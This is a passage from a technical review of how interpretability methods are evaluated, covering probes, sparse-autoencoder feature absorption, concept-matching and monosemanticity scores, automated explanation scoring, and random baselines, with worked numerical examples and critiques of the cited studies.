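For object colours in Llama Base, the probe scored 0.824 and its control scored 0.882. There are only about eight colours, so a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten without looking at the object. The control correctly shows that the probe's high score is not evidence that it found the colours. Nadaf also treats the result as the strongest evidence of steering without decodability, but the test could hardly have detected colour information even if it was there. In Gemma Base, the probe also scored below its control, even though the logit lens could read the colours.

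Three of the five cases that no decoder could read involve object colours. A fourth is synonyms in Mistral Instruct, where the probe scored 0.049. On such tasks, many test answers may never appear as training answers, which makes them hard for the probe to predict. This could also explain why the probe failed completely on the past tense, which the logit lens read perfectly. The fifth case, first letters in Llama Base, is better evidence because the same letters recur across words, though a stronger decoder might still find them.

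The decoders were also applied only to activations from before the steering vector was added, and that vector may carry the instruction to perform the task. Nadaf favours this interpretation because even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy mostly pointed to unrelated tokens when passed through the output layer. But the decoders were not used to test whether the activations reveal which task the model is performing. The results therefore show that adding a direction can change a model's behaviour even when the decoders can't read the answer from its activations, but they don't show that the model uses information no probe could find.

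### What interventions add, and how they mislead

A successful intervention shows that changing the activations changes the output, which probe accuracy alone can't show. Attributing that effect to a particular property requires more evidence. If the intervention is meant to remove the property, the experimenter has to check that a new probe can no longer read it and that removing an equally large random part of the activations does less damage.

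As with the twin dog units, redundancy can hide what a network depends on. *Refit the Probe* found that removing any single direction from layer 22 of Mamba-130M had no clear effect on Parity. But replacing the layer's activation vector at one position with the vector from a run that had a different correct answer closed 97.5% of the gap between the two runs in the score for that other answer. The activation vector was therefore nearly sufficient to determine the answer, even though no single direction in it was necessary.

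Interventions can also create activations that the network doesn't normally produce. The paper cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that changing activations along a direction can affect the output through a normally inactive pathway. Suppose unit A encodes a property but has no connection to the output, while unit B affects the output but is always 0. The activations (A, B) are (0, 0) without the property and (1, 0) with it. A probe can read the property from the direction (1, 1)/√2, because the two states have different values along it.

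If an experimenter takes the value along this direction from the second state and inserts it into the first, the result is (0.5, 0.5). Unit B is now active and the output changes, as if the network used the property. But B is never active on ordinary inputs, so the experiment created the effect it was meant to detect. Replacing both activations with those from the second state would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

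## Matching learned features to annotated concepts

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come without labels, so researchers have to work out which concept each one represents, if any. The simplest method is to compare every latent with every concept in a labelled dataset and keep the best match. Network Dissection does this for units, using intersection over union (IoU) to score each match. This method often works badly for SAEs because one concept can be divided among several latents.

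### Splitting and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that indicate the first letter of a token in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for tokens starting with "l" and one for those starting with "L". To detect this feature splitting, they trained a probe on the best k latents and checked whether adding one more raised its F1 by over 0.03.

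Split latents are fairly easy to interpret, but feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on the token "short". A latent specific to the word "short" activated instead. Its "starts with S" component was only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and this effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

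Absorption results from the penalty on total activation. Suppose an input contains a general feature and a specific one, with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. If every dictionary direction has length 1, two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to represent the input. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs only √2, or about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic activations built from four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made a specific feature, active on 5% of inputs, appear only together with a general one, active on 25%. The general feature's latent now fired only when the specific feature was absent, which left it active on 20% of inputs. As a detector of the general feature, it had perfect precision, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. Counting the general feature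 as present when either its own latent or the specific feature's latent fires would raise the F1 to 1.

For real SAEs, they define

absorption rate = tokens with absorption / tokens the probe classifies correctly

A token counts as a case of absorption only if the probe correctly classifies its first letter, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent that points partly in the probe's direction has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases in which several other latents together encode the letter or a main latent fires weakly. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

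### Earlier scores for known factors

Researchers faced a similar matching problem in work on disentanglement, which trains networks to describe data with a few latent variables, ideally one for each underlying factor. In generated images, these factors, such as an object's shape or position, are known. The mutual information gap compares the two latents that reveal most about a factor:

gap = [I(best latent; factor) − I(second-best latent; factor)] / H(factor)

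The score is the average gap over all factors. If two latents hold the same information about a factor, that factor's gap is zero, even if both latents represent it perfectly.

Another approach is to train a model to predict each factor from all the latents and record how much each latent contributes. The resulting disentanglement score is high if each latent contributes to only one factor, the completeness score is high if each factor depends on only one latent, and the informativeness score measures how accurate the predictions are. Splitting a concept across several latents lowers completeness but doesn't necessarily lower the other two scores. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) matches concepts and learned representations one to one, starting with the pair where a small neural network best predicts the concept from the representation.

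Concept bottleneck models avoid the matching problem, because they learn to predict human-labelled concepts first and then base their final answer on them. Each concept therefore has an assigned representation. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, test these representations with a concept alignment score. They cluster images by their representation of one concept and calculate

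homogeneity = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label)

Suppose five of ten images show a red bird, and clustering by the representation of "red" gives two groups of five, one with four red birds and the other with one. Knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72, so the homogeneity is 0.28. The concept alignment score averages homogeneity over all concepts and over different numbers of clusters, up to one cluster per image. With one image per cluster, homogeneity is 1 for any representation, so even a useless representation scores above zero.

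### Matching a concept to a group of latents

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched each concept to a small group of latents. They trained SAEs on image representations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They took the concept labels from CUB, which contains bird photographs with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with 80 types of object.

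They treat a latent as "on" for an image if its activation is above zero. For each attribute, they then build a group as follows:

1. List the images that have the attribute.
2. Find the latent that best matches the list.
3. Add it to the group if this raises the group's F1 for the attribute. The group counts as "on" when any of its latents is on. If F1 doesn't rise, stop.
4. Remove the images on which the new latent is on from the list, and return to step 2.

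Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 6 out of 10, and there are three latents.

| Latents | On for images | Correct images | F1 for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 4, 5, 7 | 2 | 0.44 |
| C | 6, 8, 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 0.83 |
| A, B or C | 1 to 9 | 6 | 0.80 |

The method chooses A first, which leaves images 4, 5 and 6 on the list. B matches this shorter list with an F1 of 0.67, and adding it raises the group's F1 to 0.83. C would cover image 6 but add two false positives, so the method stops. (The paper's formula for the final score joins the latents with AND, which would give A and B a score of 0 because they are never on together. Its algorithm uses OR.)

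Shortening the list prevents redundant choices. If a fourth latent were on for the same images as A, picking the two best individual latents would select both and leave the F1 at 0.67. In one COCO experiment with groups of ten, this simpler method's score fell to 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048, while groups built step by step scored 0.34 and 0.40.

Klotz and colleagues recommend groups of up to three latents. In step 2, they prefer a variant of F1 that weights precision above recall, since latents added later can cover missed images but can't remove false positives. Groups did better than single latents for every type of SAE. But with up to 20 latents allowed, only about half of the CUB attributes needed five or fewer, so a limit of three leaves some attributes incomplete. Absorption could be one reason, because a general concept may have gaps that many specialised latents fill.

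A larger dictionary also offers more chances of a lucky match. The score of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract it:

adjusted score = mean F1 of the trained SAE − mean F1 of an untrained SAE

The untrained SAE still receives representations from a trained vision model, so it serves as a random-feature baseline. On CUB, the scores stayed well below those of linear probes trained on the same representations, so the representations contained much of the attribute information, but a few latents did not capture it.

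### Changing one attribute in the image

A latent can match an attribute because it detects something else that often appears with that attribute. Klotz and colleagues matched one latent to "sports ball", but its top four images were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. To find such cases, they used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs, a bird's attribute changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. In another 2,534, one type of object disappears from a scene.

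For each pair, they record whether the group matched to the attribute switches on (+1), switches off (−1) or stays the same (0). The perturbation score is

score = mean change for added attributes − mean change for removed attributes

Suppose in ten pairs the group for "spotted" switches on six times and off once, while the group for "solid" switches off four times and on once. The mean changes are 0.5 and −0.3, and the score is their difference, 0.8. The maximum score is 2 for the birds but only 1 for the scenes, where objects are never added, so the bird and scene scores are not directly comparable.

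Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone. On average, 12% of these groups switched on or off in the scenes and 21% in the bird pictures. They consider these rates low, but 21% is sizeable. Some switches may have been legitimate, because related attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can share a latent for "yellow". Others may have come from faulty edits, since reviewers in a blind check rejected 10.7% of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed.

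Klotz and colleagues describe the perturbation score as a test of causal alignment. It tests whether changing an attribute in the image affects the latents, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the intervention doesn't change the latents directly, so it can't show that the vision model uses those latents.

### Do larger dictionaries help?

Klotz and colleagues compared four types of SAE that differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number for each image, BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The table shows how the scores changed with the number of latents for SAEs trained on CLIP.

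| SAE type | Birds: adjusted match | Birds: perturbation | Scenes: adjusted match | Scenes: perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Highest at 2,048 | Highest at a small size, then falls sharply | Levels off at about 512–1,024 | Falls beyond that range |
| BatchTopK | Highest at 512 | Similar to the match | Levels off at about 512–1,024 | Falls beyond that range |
| Matryoshka | Highest at 256 | Similar to the match | Stable or rising at large sizes | Highest at 2,048 |
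| JumpReLU | Rises to 4,096 after a dip at 256 | Roughly stable | Levels off at about 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

The clearest conflict is for TopK SAEs on birds, where the match score kept improving up to 2,048 latents while the response to edits got much worse. For the scenes, the match and perturbation scores were nearly uncorrelated across SAEs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate SAE sizes offer the best trade-off.

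This advice is reasonable for some of the SAEs, but not all. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on DINOv2 responded best to edited birds at the largest sizes. Overfitting may also contribute on CUB, where BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed unseen bird images less accurately as their dictionaries grew. This did not happen on COCO.

### Scores for monosemanticity

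Instead of asking which concept a latent represents, researchers can ask whether it represents only one. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a score that needs no concept labels. They rescale a latent's activations to run from 0 to 1 and use a separate image encoder to measure the similarity s of every pair of images. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) is an average weighted by activation:

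MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. Suppose three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0.2, the first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The MS is 0.94/1.4, or 0.67, compared with an unweighted average of 0.37.

To test MS, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units or latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The answers agreed with MS in 82.8% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 100% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but 56.6%, close to guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. Like Network Dissection's labels, the test covered only the strongest activations.

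MS depends heavily on the image encoder. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the original units in CLIP's last layer had an average MS of 0.0135 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. The scores hardly varied from unit to unit, so they probably reflect little more than the average similarity between any two images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured that average on another dataset and found 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

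The same concern applies to comparisons between kinds of data. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports an MS of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for language in one layer, and suggests that monosemantic concepts are harder for SAEs to learn from images. That conclusion requires unrelated images to be about as similar to each other, on average, as unrelated pieces of text are.

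Reporting only the best latent can also mislead. For BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP's last layer, the highest MS rose from 0.57 to 1.00 as the dictionary grew 64-fold, while the average rose from 0.12 to 0.19 and then fell to 0.13. A larger dictionary has more candidates for the top score, and a latent that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the encoder by using the SAE's own latents. For each pair of images that activate a latent, they divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one. They then average this ratio over the pairs, so a latent scores high if the images that activate it have similar sets of active latents. This assumes that a concept appears in consistent surroundings, such as wings with beaks and feathers. A perfect latent for "red" might score poorly because it fires on cars, tomatoes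 and sunsets. SAEs trained on BLIP2, another vision-language model, scored lower as training progressed.

#### A score that does need labels

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) of Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, has a similar name but requires concept labels. It uses decision trees to predict a concept from the latents. According to the project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, the score for one concept is

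FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

Here a₀ is the accuracy of the best single latent. The local term is twice the drop in accuracy when that latent is removed, and the global term is 1 minus the average gain from letting the tree use more latents. If the best latent is 90% accurate, accuracy falls to 60% without it, and extra latents add an average of 2 percentage points, then FMS is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.98)/2, or about 0.71.

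Ordinary SAEs averaged an FMS of 0.27 on tasks such as detecting toxic text, compared with 0.52 for SAEs that Härle and colleagues had trained on the concept labels. But latents that contain no information can still get an FMS of 0.25, because with two equally common classes, a₀ would be 0.5, the local term 0 and the global term 1. The ordinary SAEs' average is therefore hard to interpret by itself, since an informative latent with a close duplicate can score about the same as a useless one.

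#### Testing the scores on untrained autoencoders

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. A score that measures learned concepts should be much lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations.

| Score | Birds (CUB) | Scenes (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 match, single latents or groups | Passed | Passed |
| Perturbation score | Passed, near zero without training | Passed, near zero without training |
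| MS | Failed | Failed |
| FMS | Failed | Passed |
| CKNNA | Failed | Failed |

CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the vision model's representation stay close together in the SAE's. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This may be because random directions can preserve the distances between images without representing any concept.

MS and FMS failed partly because Klotz and colleagues averaged them over all latents. They acknowledge that neither score was designed to evaluate a whole SAE. The human comparisons suggest that MS may still be useful for ranking the latents within one SAE. The result casts more doubt on the argument that SAEs' higher average MS shows they are more monosemantic than the original units. An untrained TopK SAE is sparse too, and each of its latents responds to images that lie in a similar direction in the vision model's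 representation. Some of the gain in MS may therefore come from sparsity alone.

Even a score that passes these checks may not measure what every researcher means by "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that a unit can meet one common criterion and fail another. It argues that only two criteria define the term: the unit corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further would not improve the explanation. Similarity among the images that most activate a unit is only indirect evidence for either criterion.

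### Do annotations cover everything interpretable?

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as how closely an SAE's features align with concepts that people understand, and they use annotations to represent those concepts. The definition is plausible, but the annotations cover far fewer concepts than people can understand. For example, they matched one group of latents to "orange upperparts", and three of the group's four top images counted as errors because the birds were orange underneath. A person would easily interpret these latents as "orange", but CUB has separate labels for the colour of each body part. In other cases the labels were wrong, as with a visibly striped bird that lacked the label "striped breast".

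Other researchers make similar allowances. *SPARC* (2025), which compares latents across models, notes that a monosemantic feature may not fit a dataset's labels perfectly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that their concept representations capture meaning beyond the labels used to train them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses human-labelled concepts as partial anchors. It examines whether some of an SAE's concepts can recover the labelled ones, without requiring the rest to match anything.

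The match score of Klotz and colleagues similarly averages over attributes and leaves out latents that match none of them. Each attribute is matched to a group of up to three latents, so the 312 CUB attributes can use at most 936. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, at least 77% do not affect the score. For COCO's 80 object types, the share is at least 94%. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents represent backgrounds or low-level patterns.

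A high match score is therefore good evidence that an SAE has latents for the listed concepts, but a low one could mean that its latents are uninterpretable, that they represent unlisted concepts, or that they divide the listed ones differently. The conclusion about dictionary size is also limited, because the best size for matching a list of concepts depends on how detailed the list is. If a larger SAE replaced one latent for "dog" with 50 latents for individual breeds, its match with COCO's single "dog" label would get worse, although a dog breeder might find it easier to interpret. Free-text descriptions aren't restricted to a fixed list, but they need a different kind of score.

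## Scoring written explanations against random baselines

A large SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models instead. One model, the explainer, reads passages in which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. Another, the scorer, uses only that description to predict where the latent will fire in new passages. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

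### From examples to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 and score the descriptions. In simulation scoring, GPT-4 uses a description to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly.

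Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with cheaper yes-or-no questions. An SAE latent is silent on almost all text, so they consider it more important to predict whether it fires than how strongly. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens through the language model and the SAE, and record where the latent fires.
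2. Show the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. Give the scorer the description and a mix of 100 passages in which the latent fires and 100 in which it doesn't.
4. For detection scoring, ask whether the latent fires anywhere in each passage. For fuzzing, mark some tokens in each passage and ask whether the marks are correct.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

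The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another. The description of one latent as firing on web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognise marked text as part of a web address, but for simulation it had to predict which parts of the address activated the latent.

A low score can also come from the explainer rather than the latent. One latent fired on text about food. When the explainer was given only the latent's strongest activations, its description scored 0.89 on detection. When it was given a random sample, it missed the pattern and its description scored 0.54. For a latent that fired on "buffer" and related words, the strongest examples produced a description that was too narrow and scored 0.74, while a wider sample produced one that scored 0.93. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating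 SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object to this kind of score because it mixes the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent.

### Vague descriptions and easy negatives

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 10,000 of a million passages contain "stop" and the latent fires in 500 of these, 300 times after "don't" and 200 times after "won't". A detection test uses 50 passages in which the latent fires, 30 with "don't" and 20 with "won't", and 50 in which it doesn't.

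| Description | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy when every negative contains "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 99.5% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

The first description scores nearly perfectly on the random test because only about 1% of the negatives contain "stop". Across all million passages, 95% of its positive predictions would be wrong. It also scores higher on the random test than the second description, which is too narrow but produces no false positives.

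Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random negatives rarely contain the relevant word and can't show whether the context matters. They suggest taking negatives from passages that activate similar latents, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a latent from its closest neighbours.

### Scores with several parts

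*FADE* (2025) combines four scores, because a single one can give an incomplete or misleading picture. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, use the first three:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes new passages from the description alone. The score is high if these activate the latent more than control passages do.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model rates how well natural passages match the description. The score is high if the matching passages consistently activate the latent.
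- **Purity:** this uses the same kind of ratings to test whether the description separates passages with high activation from those with low activation.
- **Faithfulness:** the experimenter amplifies or ablates the latent while the model writes, and checks whether the resulting text matches the description. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares the highest share of matching texts at any setting with the share after ablation.

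The vague description "stop" would score poorly on clarity, because a model given only this word would write many sentences without "don't" or "won't". It would also score lower on responsiveness if the natural passages included enough ordinary uses of "stop".

Only faithfulness tests what the latent does to the model's output. A latent that fires on every occurrence of "papers" and on nothing else could get the highest scores on the other three. An untrained network can also have such a latent, as long as the network gives "papers" the same vector each time.

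### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
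- the model at "step 0", before any training;
- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a similar version that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the model can't tell which token it is.

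Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing and reported the AUROC. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding they cite, that the scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

Paulo and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomly initialised only the SAE, which scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with about 0.75 for trained SAEs. The score is therefore much better at distinguishing trained SAEs from random ones than at distinguishing trained language models from random ones.

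Many latents from the random models were simple. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but was generally lower in the random ones. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores, whereas the trained model had some latents with both high entropy and high scores, a difference that average scores hide.

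Heap and colleagues propose two causes. First, text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve. If an input is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and D their directions, multiplying it by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active, but in new directions. Second, random networks may make their inputs look sparser. In a test with artificial data, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct data built from sparse features than to reconstruct Gaussian noise equally well. The difference nearly disappeared after both had passed through a small random network, which suggests that the network had made even noise look sparse. Heap and colleagues do not determine which cause matters more.

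High scores on a random network may be accurate, because such a network still carries information about its input. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may be faithfully describing this simple processing. A high score can then be correct about the latent without being evidence of what the model learned. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion, reports that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. That is plausible, since latents that fire on one token are the easiest to describe.

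### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, about 20 of which could be active at once, so these settings matched the data.

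They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average. For recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest latent's direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are identical. The table shows the share of features with a similarity above 0.8.

| Feature frequencies | SAE type | Explained variance | Features recovered |
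|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | TopK | Not given here | 99.9% |
| All equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.67 | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Very unequal | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| Very unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

TopK succeeded when all features were equally frequent, so they were recoverable even though the other SAEs failed to recover them. When the frequencies were unequal, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations in this dataset, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

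Korznikov and colleagues argue that features would be even harder to recover from real activations, because real features are correlated. But the synthetic data have unusually many active features, about one for every five dimensions. The paper's main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B use 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14. If real features are similarly sparse, they may be easier to recover in that respect.

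### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Real activations have no known features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that restrict what an SAE can learn. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder gives each latent a direction for rebuilding the activations. There were three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
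- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder weights are random and stay fixed, while the activation thresholds and decoder learn.

The main comparison used SAEs with 73,728 latents in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing finds the latent most closely associated with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and tests how well it predicts that concept. For example, causal editing replaces some of the "Paris" latents with "Tokyo" latents to make the model put Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. The table shows averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs.

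| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on all three tests. The best baseline scores for interpretability and causal editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the best for sparse probing comes from the Frozen Decoder.

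Saying that random baselines "match" trained SAEs also overstates many of the individual comparisons. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and they reconstructed the activations significantly better in all 30. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two perform equally well. Small gaps are even harder to interpret. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that repeated evaluations of the same SAE are noisier than one might expect.

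#### What the scores leave out

The interpretability result comes from a single run with 200 latents per SAE. The test for each latent used 50 passages that activated it and 50 random ones that didn't. As the "stop" example shows, a vague description can score very well on such a test, so harder negatives might have revealed a larger gap. The Frozen Encoder did much worse than the Soft-Frozen Decoder on this test, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

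The causal editing score has a different problem. It averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. One Frozen Decoder for the language model Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. All the other SAEs for that layer, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines were close to the trained SAEs there because none of them edited much better than an SAE that had learned nothing. Only the Gemma layer in the table showed a clear editing ability that a baseline could match.

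#### How random are the baselines?

Each baseline still learns a great deal. Sparse probing depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder's encoder is fully trained, so this baseline's good probing score is weak evidence that random latents suffice. The researchers drew the directions that scored 0.69 from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so those directions were not completely arbitrary either. Directions drawn uniformly scored 0.669.

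The Frozen Encoder is a stricter baseline for probing. It scored 0.638, significantly below the trained SAE but well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some latents among tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by accident, which is the multiple-comparisons problem from the first section.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

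v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely, so v can have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match with the feature, but it doesn't rule out a strong partial one.

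Their own results suggest that this partial freedom matters for editing. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, even though the highest possible similarity to a perpendicular feature fell from 0.6 to 0.31. With comparable but fixed directions, the score was 0.562. So even a small learned change to the decoder seems to be enough for most of the editing ability. This still supports the main criticism, since latents that point mostly in random directions can pass the test, but it doesn't show that fully random latents can.

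Korznikov and colleagues also answer the objection that SAEs may represent concepts through groups of latents. When they repeated sparse probing with the best five latents, the strongest baseline was only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAE. They add that researchers usually label and steer single latents, and that these uses would be undermined if only groups of latents represented concepts. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend comparing every new type of SAE with all three baselines.

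### Do better explanations predict better steering?

A high explanation score would be more useful if it showed which SAEs are good for changing a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. They steered each model along the direction of a single latent while it wrote, and a language model rated from 0 to 2 how well the text expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

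The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of SAEs. Without ties,

τ = share of pairs ranked the same way − share of pairs ranked the opposite way

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and slightly negative, but not significant, in the two least sparse groups.

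Many latents have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues also selected those that most changed the model's confidence about its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering score, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B. The correlation between explanation scores and the improvement from selection was −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best.

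Their calculation uses each SAE's percentage improvement rather than its final steering score, so it doesn't test that claim directly. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but it improves by 100% while the first improves by 200%. More interpretable SAEs could therefore have the best steering latents even if they gain less from selection.

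Studies of individual units also suggest that explanation scores are a poor guide to causal effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined Bills and colleagues' most confident descriptions and found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and how well a description matched the effect of intervening on a latent. One latent made the model write words about reputation, but the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. Such a latent will score as hard to interpret if the score depends only on when it fires, even though its effect on the output is easy to describe.

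## Testing methods on models whose mechanism is known

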